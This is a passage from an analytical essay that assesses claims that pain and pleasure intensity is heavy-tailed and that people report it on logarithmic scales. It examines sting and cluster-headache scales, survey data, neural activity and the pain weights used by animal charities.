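Answering critics online, Gómez-Emilsson argued that people notice that a pain has got worse when it is 10 per cent worse, not when it is one unit worse. He infers that they count upwards in multiples without meaning to, so a rating of 7 is many multiplications above a rating of 2. In *Review of Log Scales*, Gómez-Emilsson (2022) compares this to the story of the chessboard, in which grains of rice double on every square until no kingdom can supply them. He also finds it absurd to think that barely noticeable pinpricks could ever add up to the worst pains.

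Weber's law does not show which of his two explanations is right, because it relates one physical quantity to another and, as *Grasping follows Weber's law* observes, requires no claim about what goes on inside the subject. His preferred explanation is also incompatible with Fechner's. If each noticeable step adds 5 per cent to the stimulus and 10 per cent to the feeling, the feeling grows roughly as the square of the stimulus, which is a power law like Stevens's. Brentano's law, also called Ekman's law, holds that a noticeable step is a fixed fraction of the sensation, and *A Unified Theory of Psychophysical Laws in Auditory Intensity Perception* connects it with Stevens's power law for loudness. So anyone who uses Weber's law to support the reporting claim in this way has to give up the stimulus claim.

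People's ratings need not be logarithmic even if the smallest difference they can notice is proportional to the size of what they're rating. The smallest difference in length we can notice is roughly proportional to the length, yet most people judge a 20-centimetre line to be about twice as long as a 10-centimetre one.

Even if both parts of the argument hold, the range need not be wide. The dol experiments found 21 noticeable steps in heat pain. If each of the 20 steps above the first multiplies the feeling by 1.1, the strongest pain is only about 7 times the faintest, compared with 21 times if the steps are equal. Multiplying gives a wider range than equal steps only if each step adds more than about 16 per cent. A very wide range also requires enough steps. At 10 per cent each, a hundredfold range takes about 48 steps, and a range of a hundred thousand takes about 121. The count of 21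 may well be too low for pain in general.

### Stings

The essay also cites people who made pain scales, including the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let ants, bees and wasps sting him and rated the pain from 1 to 4. In a 2017 interview that Gómez-Emilsson quotes, Schmidt puts a honeybee at 2, a harvester ant at 3 and a bullet ant at 4. He says that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. If every step is tenfold, a sting at level 4 is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as painful as one at level 1.

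*Pain and Lethality Induced by Insect Stings* (Schmidt 2019) sets a honeybee sting at 2 on the sting pain scale and places two stings at different levels if the person stung would clearly know that one hurt considerably more than the other. This definition includes no factor of ten. A sting twice as painful as another would presumably meet the test, and if each step doubled the pain, level 4 would be 8 times as painful as level 1. Schmidt calls the scale "semi-quantitative", and the ratings rely on the victim's memory of earlier stings.

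Schmidt's use of the ratings does not suggest a strict tenfold rule either. He averages them, giving ants a mean of 1.62 and social wasps 2.18. One sting at level 1 and one at level 3 average to level 2, the same as a honeybee sting, but if each level were ten times as intense as the one below, their average intensity would be about five times that of a honeybee sting. This does not matter for Schmidt's purpose, which was to find venoms worth studying.

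The comparison of ten stings to one is also ambiguous, because ten bees could sting at once or one after another. Ten brief pains in a row might match one long pain of the same intensity. Schmidt reports that harvester ant venom causes waves of pain for four to eight hours, so his remark in the interview may partly reflect duration. The scale excludes duration because it covers only the immediate, acute pain.

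### Cluster headaches

Cluster headaches are attacks of extreme pain on one side of the head, often around the eye. Bob Kipple, who had them, devised the KIP scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and describes what people do at each level. At KIP-6 they wake up grumbling but can get back to sleep. At KIP-8 they scream and bang their heads, and at KIP-10 they go to the emergency room and have thoughts of suicide. *The Kip Scale*, from the British patients' organisation OUCH(UK), presents the levels as a guide and adds that there is no KIP-11, contrary to what some believe.

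Gómez-Emilsson quotes a statement that a KIP-10 is "ten times as intense" as a KIP-5, and takes this to show that the KIP scale's creator and users regard the scale as logarithmic. If every point multiplies the pain by the same factor, that factor is the fifth root of 10, or about 1.58. The nine points from KIP-1 to KIP-10 multiply the pain by about 63.

People who know only that pain scales are logarithmic know very little about how bad the worst pain is, because the multiplier differs so much between scales. A rise of two points means about 2.5 times the pain on the KIP scale and 100 times on Schmidt's. The highest level on the KIP scale is therefore 63 times as intense as the lowest, which is more than the factor of 10 one gets by taking the numbers at face value but less than the hundredfold range in the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis. On Schmidt's scale the highest level is 1,000 times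 as intense as the lowest, and extending his multiplier to a ten-point scale would make a 10 a billion times as intense as a 1.

The statement about KIP-10 comes from *Busting Protocol*, a guide by the American patients' group Clusterbusters, not from Kipple. It describes a separate pain tracker by Bob Wold rather than the KIP scale by itself. The tracker multiplies points for an attack's intensity by points for its duration. But the table beneath the statement gives 10 points for KIP-10, only twice the 5 points for KIP-5. Only the duration points rise steeply, from 11 for an attack of 30 to 44 minutes to 100 for one of two hours or more.

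Wold's sentence may express what patients feel and the table may be a simplification, or the table may reflect the tracker he intended. Either way, he chose the factor rather than measuring it, and so did Schmidt. Anyone can stipulate that each point on a scale multiplies intensity by ten, or that it adds a fixed amount. The stipulation becomes evidence only if something independent, such as a trade-off between intensity and duration, yields the same ratios.

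Gómez-Emilsson replies that experiences would fill a logarithmic scale to the top only if they really differed that much. If the worst sting were eight times the mildest, a scale with tenfold steps would need only two levels. This argument would work if Schmidt had first measured a tenfold difference and then added a level whenever a sting exceeded it. But he sorted stings by whether they hurt considerably more, so finding stings at all four levels shows only that at least four distinguishable grades of pain exist.

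The essay's other example, the Scoville scale for chilli peppers, gives even less support. A pepper's Scoville number is how much it must be diluted before nobody can taste the heat. Gómez-Emilsson expects the logarithm of this number to predict how much pain people report. It might, but a tenfold increase in chilli could raise a report by one point for either of two reasons. The feeling may rise by a small fixed amount, as under the stimulus claim, or it may rise tenfold and people compress it when they give a number.

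### Reports of extreme states

Gómez-Emilsson also cites people's descriptions of their most extreme experiences, including his own. After cutting a very hot pepper with bare hands, he had burning pain for eight hours, at first mostly at a level he rated 4 out of 10, with brief moments at 5. The two levels felt different in kind. At 4 he felt countless disorganised, burning pinpricks, and at 5 they seemed to synchronise and arrive in waves. He suspects that pain goes through several such transitions as it increases, each to a level far more intense than the last.

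For more intense states, he relies on other people's reports. He writes that 100 micrograms of LSD may make experience 50 per cent more intense than ordinary life, 200 micrograms feel two to three times as intense, and 300 micrograms may reach ten times. People who had taken a strong dose of the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT usually told him it was at least 100 times as intense as normal experience. He argues that these states have room for more pleasure or pain because each moment seems to contain more time and space.

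These comparisons mostly concern the intensity of experience as a whole. A drug could make colours and thoughts overwhelming without making them a hundred times as pleasant. Reports of seizures are more relevant to pleasure, because some people with epilepsy feel ecstasy just before or during one. One 64-year-old woman described an "immense joy" beyond physical sensation. Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, gave the experience to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*. Myshkin says a person would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds of it.

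Myshkin's remark about trading ten years for five seconds of bliss is a character's way of saying that nothing else compares. It shouldn't be taken literally, which would make the bliss more than 60 million times as good as ordinary life. Someone who has just taken a powerful drug and says "a hundred times" may mean much the same as Myshkin. Such reports are good evidence that many people badly underestimate the extremes, but they don't give a reliable multiplier. A chronic pain patient quoted in the essay calls the difference between 6 and 10 "exponential", a word that in ordinary speech often just means very large.

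### Bursts of brain activity

The last argument comes from neuroscience. A neuronal avalanche is a cascade in which active neurons set off others, which set off more in turn. Most avalanches are small, but their sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. In the essay, Gómez-Emilsson notes that avalanches make up a large share of brain activity and offers this as an aid to intuition. He later told critics that it could serve as a stronger argument. If the intensity of an experience is roughly proportional to the amount of neural activity, or to some power of it, then intensity must be heavy-tailed too.

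This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose activity varies by a factor of 10,000. If intensity is proportional to activity, it also varies by a factor of 10,000. If it is proportional to the square root of activity, it varies by a factor of 100, and if it is proportional to the fourth root, by a factor of only 10. Intensity might instead grow as the logarithm of activity, which would be a version of the resource claim. In that case, if activity followed a lognormal distribution, a common heavy-tailed distribution whose logarithms form a bell curve, intensity would follow a bell curve and have no heavy tail.

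We also have good reason to doubt that the size of a burst tracks the intensity of feeling. Neuroscientists have recorded avalanches in slices of rat cortex kept alive in a dish, which presumably feel no pain. In a generalised seizure, vast numbers of neurons fire together, and the person usually loses consciousness instead of feeling something overwhelming. Which neurons are active and what they connect to must matter at least as much as how many are active.

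Gómez-Emilsson has since put the idea in a more general form, comparing pain to the weather. A weather disaster needs several conditions at once, and their effects multiply. When many independent factors multiply, their logarithms add. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the product tends towards a lognormal distribution. Inflammation, fear and lack of sleep might combine in this way to produce a few terrible pains. But if their effects on intensity add, the same reasoning leads to a bell curve, and the comparison with the weather gives no reason to think they multiply instead.

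A heavy tail would also not prove the reporting claim, since it would show how often intense feelings occur, not how people assign numbers to them. Even if pain intensity were heavy-tailed, people could still rate it linearly, giving many low numbers and an occasional 10.

### Whether extreme pain needs a logarithmic scale

One critic used this distinction to object that the worst pains may be far worse than most people imagine even if everybody uses pain scales linearly, just as the heaviest building may weigh a thousand times what most people would guess even though kilograms are a linear unit. On this view, the essay's practical lesson, that extreme suffering deserves more attention, does not depend on the claim that people report pain logarithmically. The critic added that a linear scale is the natural way to tell a doctor how one feels, and that people must be able to judge feelings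 in ordinary units before they can build a logarithmic scale.

Gómez-Emilsson conceded that he had not separated the two ideas clearly, and agreed that the lesson about extreme suffering matters more. But he maintained that people need a logarithmic scale to fit the full range of pain. If a cluster headache is hundreds of times as painful as a broken bone and is rated 10 on a linear scale, the broken bone has to be rated less than 0.1.

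If a cluster headache is a hundred times as painful as a broken leg, a linear scale with the headache at 10 would put the leg at 0.1. People who have broken a leg don't rate it that low, but most of them have never had a cluster headache, so each may be using a linear scale that ends at the worst pain they have known or can imagine. A patient who later developed cluster headaches would then move the top of the scale, and the rating for the broken leg would fall towards zero. On a logarithmic scale, the same patient could leave the leg at 6 or 7 and still say that the headache is a hundred times as bad. Researchers could test these predictions by asking people who have had both. A pilot survey of 97 people asked how many times better or worse their top experiences were than the next, but it was not designed to test how people use a scale.

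Another critic doubted that most suffering could consist of extreme pain. If it did, animals that learn from reward and punishment should spend most of their effort avoiding extreme pain, but they spend much of it on things like relieving mild hunger. Gómez-Emilsson replied that the intensity of suffering need not match its effect on behaviour. A cluster headache stops people from doing anything else, and he thinks it would do so just as thoroughly if it were a tenth or a hundredth as painful. This is plausible, but it makes his own case harder to test. If behaviour stops changing above some level of pain, we can't use choices to measure how much worse the pain gets above that level, so we lose one of the few independent checks on the reporting claim where it would be most useful.

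The same critic pointed out that mild pain is far more common than extreme pain. Suppose someone feels mild discomfort for 8,000 seconds a day and has one hour of extreme pain in a life of 80 years. The mild discomfort lasts about 65,000 hours, so the hour of extreme pain would have to be 65,000 times as intense to match it. At Schmidt's factor of 1,000, that hour would add about 1.5 per cent to the total. Gómez-Emilsson answered that the median person is a poor guide, because extreme pain falls mostly on a few people. Among the cluster headache patients in a survey he had analysed, the 10 per cent with the most frequent attacks had about 70 per cent of all attacks.

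In 2022 Gómez-Emilsson judged the overall picture "roughly correct" and described the exact numbers as a work in progress. He called for psychophysics experiments and for brain imaging of people during peak experiences. He was more cautious in the original essay, where he granted that he lacked both the evidence and the conceptual clarity to assert that intensity grows exponentially. That caution seems right, because his arguments make it plausible that people underrate the worst pains, but they leave the multiplier almost entirely undetermined.

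## How far apart mild and extreme experiences are in humans

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ran a survey in 2019 to find out how widely people's pleasures and pains vary, and published it in 2023 in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They paid 110 people $1.75 each to take the survey through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. They excluded 13 responses that seemed to come from bots or from people not taking the questions seriously, leaving 97.

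Each respondent named their three most painful and three most pleasurable experiences, and wrote a short account of the most intense of each. They rated the experiences on a slider from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. They also typed in how many times worse their most painful experience was than their second most painful, and made the same comparison for pleasure.

The median answer was 2 for both pain and pleasure. After the researchers removed ambiguous and inconsistent answers, 77 respondents remained, and at least three-quarters of them gave a ratio of 1.5 or more.

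The slider ratings imply much smaller ratios. If the scale is linear, someone who rates two pains 10 and 8 has rated the first as 1.25 times as intense as the second. On pain, 86 per cent of respondents described a larger ratio than their ratings implied, as did 88 per cent on pleasure. For most of these respondents, the ratio they described was at least one and a half times the implied one.

Either people compress their experiences when they use the slider, or they exaggerate when they say "twice as bad". The design of the slider probably explains some of the gap. Its label at 8 described pain so intense that it is hard to think of anything else. Anyone whose two worst pains both fitted that description had to rate them between 8 and 10, so the ratings could differ by at most a factor of 1.25, however different the pains felt. The typed question is biased in the other direction, because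 people tend to answer "how many times worse?" with a whole number, and the smallest whole number that reports any difference is 2. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that a future survey give examples, so that people feel able to report small ratios.

### From a ratio of two to a range of a hundred

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy get from these answers to a hundredfold range by supposing that the same ratio repeats down to the mildest experience. If each step doubles the intensity, they say about six steps are enough (the exact figure is log 100 / log 2, or 6.6). If each step multiplies it by 1.5, they say 10, though the exact figure is 11.4. They think human feeling surely has at least that many grades, so the range must be at least a hundredfold.

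Even if someone's worst pain is twice as bad as their second-worst, the second-worst need not be twice as bad as the third. Suppose their worst pains have intensities of 20, 10, 9.5 and 9, and their mildest has an intensity of 1. The worst is then twice as intense as the second-worst, but only 20 times as intense as the mildest. The respondents had already named a third experience, so asking them how the second compared with it could have shown whether the same ratio held there.

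The top ratio depends mainly on the shape of the distribution, and a wide range alone does not make it large. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy believe a wide range is enough. They write that if a person has only ten experiences, the strongest should typically be much further above the second strongest on a million-step scale than on a ten-step one, even if every level is equally likely.

For equally likely levels this is a mistake. Suppose *n* experiences have intensities drawn evenly between 0 and some maximum *M*. Once we know the largest, the other *n* − 1 are spread evenly between 0 and that value. The chance that all of them lie below a fraction *t* of the largest is *t*^(*n*−1). Setting this to one half gives the median ratio of the largest to the second largest:

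2^(1/(*n*−1)).

The median ratio does not depend on the maximum, *M*. For ten experiences, it is 1.08 whether *M* is 10 or a million. The average ratio is 1.125 on the million-step scale and about 1.11 on the ten-step scale. The difference comes from ties.

An even distribution gives a median of 2 only if people are choosing between two experiences, so the survey counts against it. A heavy-tailed distribution fits the survey better. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an experience exceeds intensity *x* is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If the second-largest experience has intensity *s*, the chance that the largest exceeds *r* times *s* is *r*^(−*a*). The median ratio of the largest to the second-largest is therefore 2^(1/*a*), however many experiences the person has had. It equals 2 when *a* is 1, which is a very heavy tail.

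Even with a tail this heavy, the full range remains uncertain, because the tail might describe only a person's few most intense experiences. If the tail begins at 8 times the intensity of the mildest pain and contains five of a person's experiences, the strongest will typically be about 60 times as intense as the mildest pain. If it contains twenty, the strongest will typically be more than 200 times as intense. The survey had no question about how many such experiences people had had.

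Imperfect memory could also inflate the ratio. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that someone may be sure which pain was their worst but pick the second worst almost at random from the next dozen. The ratio would then compare the worst pain with something like the seventh worst.

### What the simulations compare

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also used simulations to test how intensity is distributed. They simulated 1,000 people with 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences each and calculated each person's top ratio. The intensities followed a normal distribution, or bell curve, in one version and a lognormal distribution in the other. The lognormal version was closer to the survey answers in every case, and closest with 1,000 experiences per person.

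Before making the comparison, however, they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, arguing that the end points of any scale are arbitrary. But ratios don't depend on the units used, unlike the end points of a rating scale, so rescaling them removes real differences in size. For example, top ratios of 1, 1.1 and 1.5 in one group of three people and 1, 3 and 11 in another would both become 0, 0.2 and 1. The simulations therefore show that a few respondents gave much larger ratios than the rest, as the lognormal version predicts, but they can't show whether it predicts ratios of the right size.

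We estimate that, without rescaling, the simulations' normal distribution (mean 5, standard deviation 1) gives a median top ratio of about 1.07 for ten experiences and 1.03 for a thousand. If the lognormal's standard deviation of 1 applies to the logarithm of intensity, as is usual, its median ratios are about 1.5 and 1.2. These ratios are all below the survey's 2, although the lognormal's are closer. The version with 1,000 experiences, which fitted best after rescaling, is further from 2 than the version with ten.

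A wider lognormal distribution could reach a median of 2. The middle 95 per cent of experiences would have to span a factor of roughly 700 if people choose from ten experiences, or several hundred thousand if they choose from a thousand. Both figures support the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis, but only if intensity is lognormal and people who say "twice" mean it literally. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy have reportedly given their own central estimate in private correspondence as about 10,000, with a range from 100 to 100 million.

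### Whether people use rating scales linearly

The philosopher Michael Plant, of the Happier Lives Institute, argued in 2020 that people probably use 0-to-10 scales linearly. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* sets out his main argument, which he calls the Grice-Schelling hypothesis. Survey respondents want to be understood, so they interpret the scale as they expect others to, and the obvious interpretation is that the points are equally spaced. Plant adds that people's judgements of distance and income match the real quantities fairly well, and that a non-linear scale is hard to use in one's head.

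Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that people may be so used to rulers and kitchen scales that they assume equal spacing where there is none. A person can believe that they use a scale linearly and still give a 9 to two pains that differ in intensity by a factor of five. Plant's argument is about what people try to communicate, which they may fail to do at the extremes.

In a pilot survey of life satisfaction by Samuelsson and colleagues (2023), also at the Happier Lives Institute, most participants took the ends of the scale to be the most extreme levels possible. Some had in mind what was possible for any human, and others what was possible for themselves. A substantial minority instead used the extremes of their own past. Participants also gave ratings on an 11-point scale and a 10,001-point scale. Individuals were not very consistent between the two, but the average ratings were linearly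 related.

The straight line shows that people treat the 11-point scale as a coarse version of the long one. It doesn't show how either scale relates to the intensity of feeling, because someone who compresses extreme feelings in the same way on both scales will still give matching ratings.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022) compared ratings with behaviour and found that the more dissatisfied people said they were with a part of their lives, the more likely they were to try something new in it. The relationship was nearly linear. This is better evidence, because behaviour does not depend on how people use numbers. But it concerns things like jobs and homes, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy see no reason why satisfaction with a house should have the same range as pain. They also think strong emotions may lead other parts of the mind to hold back hasty decisions, in which case action would not increase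 in proportion to feeling.

To reconcile this evidence with their own, they propose a *kink* in the scale. People may use it roughly linearly up to about 8 or 9, then squeeze everything more intense into the remaining space. They compare this to a child counting to ten before a task who adds "nine and a half, nine and three quarters" to gain time. Intensity might then increase by another factor of ten or more within the last point on the scale.

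Saying that pain scales have a kink is different from saying that they are logarithmic. On a scale with a kink, a 4 is twice as intense as a 2, and only ratings near the top can differ by much more than the numbers suggest. A doctor might therefore make a serious mistake by averaging a 6 and a 10, but would not by averaging a 3 and a 5.

The kink also weakens the case for a hundredfold range. Suppose a respondent rates their second-worst pain 8 and their worst 10, and says the worst was twice as bad. If the scale is linear up to 8, the worst pain is 16 times as intense as a pain rated 1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy advise analysts to check whether their conclusions would hold if the rise from 8 to 10 were as large as the rise from 0 to 8, which gives the same 16-fold range. To reach 100, they have to rely on experiences that few respondents have had. They argue that most people have never come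 near the peaks, which is plausible, but a survey of what people remember can't confirm it.

Some researchers have tried rating scales with a higher maximum. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* describes a study in which Marlís González-Fernández and her colleagues asked 80 patients at a pain clinic to rate their pain on two scales. One was an ordinary line from no pain to the worst pain. The other was the general Labeled Magnitude Scale, whose top is the strongest sensation of any kind that a person can imagine. The patients averaged 6.13 out of 10 on the ordinary line and 4.35 on the other scale.

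The drop suggests that patients run out of room at the top of the ordinary line. But if they use both scales linearly in this region, the top of the second scale is only 6.13 / 4.35, or about 1.4, times as far from zero as the top of the first. For there to be another factor of ten in intensity, patients would have to compress the second scale too.

People who have had both an extreme pain and a more ordinary severe one can provide a better test. *Cluster Headache Is One of the Most Intensely Painful Human Conditions* (Burish et al., 2021) reports a survey of 1,604 people with cluster headaches. On average, respondents rated their headaches 9.7 on a 0-to-10 scale. Childbirth was the next highest, with an average of 7.2 among those who had experienced it.

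If these respondents used the scale linearly, a cluster headache is about 1.35 times as painful as childbirth. If it is really a hundred times as painful, they must have greatly compressed the difference. We can't tell from the ratings which is true, but anyone who thinks cluster headaches are vastly worse than childbirth has to accept that people compress pain scales. The survey could also have asked how many hours of labour would be as bad as one hour of headache.

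### Choices between long and short pains

One study asked 37 women who had just gone through labour whether they would rather have had a pain of 9 out of 10 for two hours or a pain of 1 for eighteen hours. About a third preferred the shorter, more intense pain, according to weeatquince, a researcher who posts on the EA Forum.

Pain rated 9 for two hours and pain rated 1 for 18 hours both multiply to 18, so a woman who used the scale linearly and cared only about the total amount of pain would be indifferent between them. The third of the women who chose the short pain acted as if a 9 was less than nine times as bad as a 1, so their choices don't support a very steep scale. The rest were either indifferent or acted as if a 9 was more than nine times as bad, and their choices set no upper limit on how much worse it was. Eighteen hours of labour also means exhaustion and a lost night's sleep,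 which could make the long, mild option unattractive regardless of how intense the pain is.

The measured gap between mild and severe pain can depend heavily on how researchers ask about it. In a study of people with chronic pain, researchers estimated how much mild, moderate and severe pain reduced the value of a year of life. On a paper questionnaire, the losses were 0.04, 0.14 and 0.26 of a year, which makes severe pain 6.5 times as bad as mild pain. In face-to-face interviews, the losses were 0.16, 0.26 and 0.27, which makes it 1.7 times as bad. The ratio was smaller in the interviews because the estimate for mild pain was four times as high, while the estimate for severe pain was nearly the same.

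Wallenstein and colleagues (1980) fitted power functions to patients' judgments of how intense eight verbal categories of pain were. They numbered the categories from 1 for none to 8 for excruciating. The fitted intensity of category *x* was 0.99*x*^2.99 for patients recovering from surgery and 1.19*x*^2.14 for patients with cancer.

The numbers from 1 to 8 only rank the words. "Severe" is number 7 because it comes after "strong", and nobody had established that the step from "severe" to "excruciating" is the same size as the step from "just noticeable" to "weak". If the researchers had spaced the numbers further apart towards the top, the same judgements could have produced a straight line. These exponents have encouraged the idea that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, but the curve only shows that the stronger words are further apart than the weaker ones.

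The ratios between categories don't depend on the numbering. According to the fitted functions, excruciating pain (8) was 63 times as intense as just noticeable pain (2) for the surgical patients and 19 times as intense for the cancer patients. Compared with weak pain (3), it was 19 times as intense for the surgical patients and 8 times for the cancer patients. Category 1 was the absence of pain, so the ratios of category 8 to category 1, about 500 and 86, are meaningless. They exist only because a power function with these constants gives category 1 a positive intensity.

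Ratios of 19 and 63 are larger than a 0-to-10 scale suggests when taken at face value, but smaller than the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis requires. Their accuracy depends on whether the patients' judgements reflect true ratios, and their size depends on how severe the worst pain on the wards was.

### Putting numbers on excruciating pain

Animal charities need numbers like these to choose between reforms, since some reforms shorten a brief agony and others relieve months of discomfort. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* defines the four categories that many charities use. An animal can ignore *annoying* pain most of the time and still enjoy things like play. *Hurtful* pain impairs its attention but allows it to carry out basic tasks. *Disabling* pain takes priority over almost everything else and leaves no room for enjoyment.

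The Welfare Footprint Institute associates *excruciating* pain, the top category, with screaming, violent shaking and acts that an animal would normally do anything to avoid, such as running into danger. Its scientific director, Cynthia Schuck, gives the examples of severe burns over much of the body, dismemberment and extreme torture.

Ambitious Impact (AIM), which helps people found new charities, uses these categories in a measure called suffering-adjusted days. In AIM's *SADs (Suffering-Adjusted Days)* (2024), one such day is a day of disabling pain for one human. The main formula multiplies the time an animal spends in each category by a weight for that category, then adjusts for how likely the species is to be sentient and how wide its range of welfare is. AIM calls these weights "moral weights" and says they come from academic studies and the views of staff and experts, but its description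 of the formula doesn't give their values. The name suggests that the weights may include judgements about how much a pain matters as well as how intense it is.

The values became public in discussions on the EA Forum. According to Vasco Grilo, a researcher who has examined the calculations, AIM combined two estimates in 2025 of the ratio of the intensity of excruciating pain to that of hurtful pain. An estimate of about 7 came from academic studies, and one of about 62,800 came from 77 people. AIM or another researcher had surveyed some of these people, and others had posted their own ratios on the forum. Grilo guesses that few of the 77 regularly experience disabling pain.

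AIM gave the first estimate a weight of 45 per cent and the second 55 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the kind of average one takes. A geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives

7.06^0.45 × 62,800^0.55 ≈ 1,050.

This matches the figure of 1,000 that weeatquince, who later reworked the estimates, reports for 2025. An arithmetic mean of the ratios gives 0.45 × 7.06 + 0.55 × 62,800, or about 34,500. Averaging the inverse ratios (the intensity of hurtful pain as a fraction of excruciating pain) and inverting the result gives about 16. The geometric mean is the best of the three because it gives the same answer whether one averages the ratios or their inverses. But neither the studies nor the 77 people gave a figure close to 1,000, and changing the weights by ten percentage points would more than double or halve the geometric mean.

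For 2026, weeatquince drew on 15 studies and other pieces of evidence, and the ratio of excruciating to hurtful pain fell to about 50. AIM announced the new method in *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*. In a comment there, Grilo calculates the ratio as 48, using weights of 11.7 for excruciating pain and 0.244 for hurtful pain, where disabling pain is 1.

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities instead compared the four categories with conditions in the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures ill health in lost years of healthy life. She estimated that a year of hurtful pain equals 0.1 to 0.25 lost years and a year of excruciating pain equals 60 to 150. The ratio between them is 240 to 1,500, or 600 if both estimates are at the same end of their ranges. The study's weights never exceed 1, which represents a state as bad as death, so Duffy extrapolated the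 figures for excruciating pain. Grilo's personal estimate of the ratio is 100,000.

weeatquince says that most farmed animals spend 10 to 15 seconds in excruciating pain, during slaughter. The last column of the table shows how much hurtful pain would be as bad as 15 seconds of it at each ratio.

| Estimate | Excruciating pain ÷ hurtful pain | Hurtful pain as bad as 15 seconds of excruciating pain |
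|---|---|---|
| AIM 2025, from academic studies | about 7 | under 2 minutes |
| AIM 2026 | 48 | 12 minutes |
| Duffy | 240 to 1,500 | 1 to 6 hours |
| AIM 2025, combined | about 1,000 | about 4 hours |
| AIM 2025, from 77 people | about 62,800 | 11 days |
| Grilo | 100,000 | 17 days |

At the lower ratios, the pain of slaughter matters little compared with weeks of lameness or overcrowding, but at the highest, it could be among the worst parts of an animal's short life.

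Most of these estimates are compatible with the heavy-tailed valence hypothesis, including AIM's fairly low one for 2026. If hurtful pain is a little more than twice as intense as annoying pain, a ratio of 48 between excruciating and hurtful pain makes excruciating pain a hundred times as intense as annoying pain. Duffy put a year of annoying pain at 0.01 to 0.02 lost years, which makes excruciating pain 3,000 to 15,000 times as intense as annoying pain on her figures. Only the estimate of 7 is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold range, because hurtful pain would have to be 14 times as intense as annoying pain. But all of these ratios involve someone's judgement about how to match numbers or health conditions to the four categories, so they are not independent measurements of the human range.

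Grilo thinks 48 is far too low. A ratio of 50 implies that ten hours of hurtful pain are as bad as twelve minutes of excruciating pain, and he believes practically everyone would choose the ten hours. He offered to bet $10,000 that more than two-thirds of people would. weeatquince expected people to be evenly balanced on average, with strong views on both sides, but was willing to bet only $100, which Grilo thought was too little to be worth arranging.

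They may have been thinking of different pains. To use the academic studies, weeatquince had to place the pain categories on a 0-to-10 scale, and put hurtful pain at 4.8 and excruciating pain at 10. Grilo suspects that women in a maternity ward imagine a 10 as something closer to disabling pain, and that they would not accept two hours of severe burning or torture to avoid eighteen hours of mild pain. weeatquince considers it a strong claim that a whole group systematically underestimates the worst pain imaginable, and wants evidence for it, but admits that the categories may be in the wrong places on the scale. weeatquince also expects to win or lose the bet depending on how the question is worded, because "torture" affects people more than "9.5 out of 10".

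Grilo's objection to the studies seems right. A study in which nobody had been burned or tortured can't measure how bad those things are. If the pains its participants imagined were milder than excruciating pain, treating its 10 as excruciating will make the ratio too small. But this doesn't show that 100,000 is correct, because the people who prefer very high ratios have mostly not felt excruciating pain either, and their answers may reflect horror at the description. Grilo has proposed asking people with cluster headaches to make the trade-offs, since they may have felt both disabling and excruciating pain recently. Morgan Fairless of AIM replied that he found such surveys interesting but would spend the money on other research, partly because he doubted that answers from such a specific group would apply more widely.

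In April 2026, AIM decided to report the time spent in each category of pain separately, without weighting, and to keep the combined figure for information only. In the discussion of *Growth Research, a Methods Site, and SADs 2.0 (AIM Research Update)*, it said it had struggled to put numbers on the scaling "in a way that satisfies us". The Welfare Footprint Institute had already declined to weight its categories, because it thinks nobody yet understands how they compare.

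Separate figures for each kind of pain are enough when a reform reduces every kind, but not when it reduces one and increases another. In those cases, the Welfare Footprint Institute suggests that analysts look for the weight at which the decision would change. Suppose a reform spares each hen 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of hurtful pain but adds one minute of excruciating pain. The reform does more good than harm if a minute of excruciating pain is less than 6,000 times as bad as a minute of hurtful pain. That is the case under AIM's estimate for 2026 and Duffy's whole range, but not under Grilo's figure or the answers of the 77 people.

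## What limits intensity in human and animal brains

There must be some limit to how intense a feeling a brain can produce, because a brain has a finite number of cells and each can do only so much. That limit might be just above the worst pains and best pleasures people report, or far beyond them. Biologists understand several of the mechanisms that make brain activity level off, but it is much harder to tell how intense a feeling is when those mechanisms take effect.

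### Ceilings in cells and circuits

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses, or spikes. During the *refractory period* after each spike, the neuron at first can't fire at all, and then can fire only with difficulty. The first part lasts about a millisecond, so a neuron can't fire much more than 1,000 times a second, and most fire far less often. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that this limits experience to the extent that experience depends on firing, but reply that we can't infer from it where the limit is.

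Even if we knew the maximum firing rate of neurons, we could not infer the maximum intensity of a feeling from it, because intensity may not rise in proportion to brain activity. A worse pain may also involve more neurons, and a thousand neurons each firing 500 times a second produce half a million spikes a second.

Receptors, the molecules that detect heat, pressure or chemicals, can also reach a limit. In the simplest case, a chemical at concentration *C* occupies a fraction *C*/(*C* + *K*) of its receptors, where *K* is the concentration that fills half of them. At 9 times *K*, it occupies 90 per cent, and an elevenfold increase from there raises that only to 99 per cent. Experimenters can find the cap on a particular type of cell by measuring where its response levels off.

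A limit in one patch of skin or one set of receptors does not establish a cap on feeling. The top of the dol scale, where hotter light stopped hurting more, may reflect saturation or damage in the small patch of skin tested. A burn over a whole arm activates many more nerve endings. When all of a cell's receptors are occupied, the effect also depends on the cell's response. Buprenorphine, for example, is an opioid that only partially activates its main receptor, so it can fill nearly all of those receptors and still have a weaker maximum effect than some other opioids.

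Brain areas that represent the value of rewards often rescale their signals to whatever is on offer. One way of doing this is *divisive normalization*, in which a circuit divides the signal for each option by the combined signal for all of them. A simple version gives the response to an option of value *V* as

R = R_max × V / (σ + total value of all options),

where R_max is the highest possible response and σ is a constant. Suppose R_max is 100 and σ is 10. Two options worth 10 and 20 produce responses of 25 and 50. If both become a hundred times as valuable, the responses rise only to about 33 and 66.

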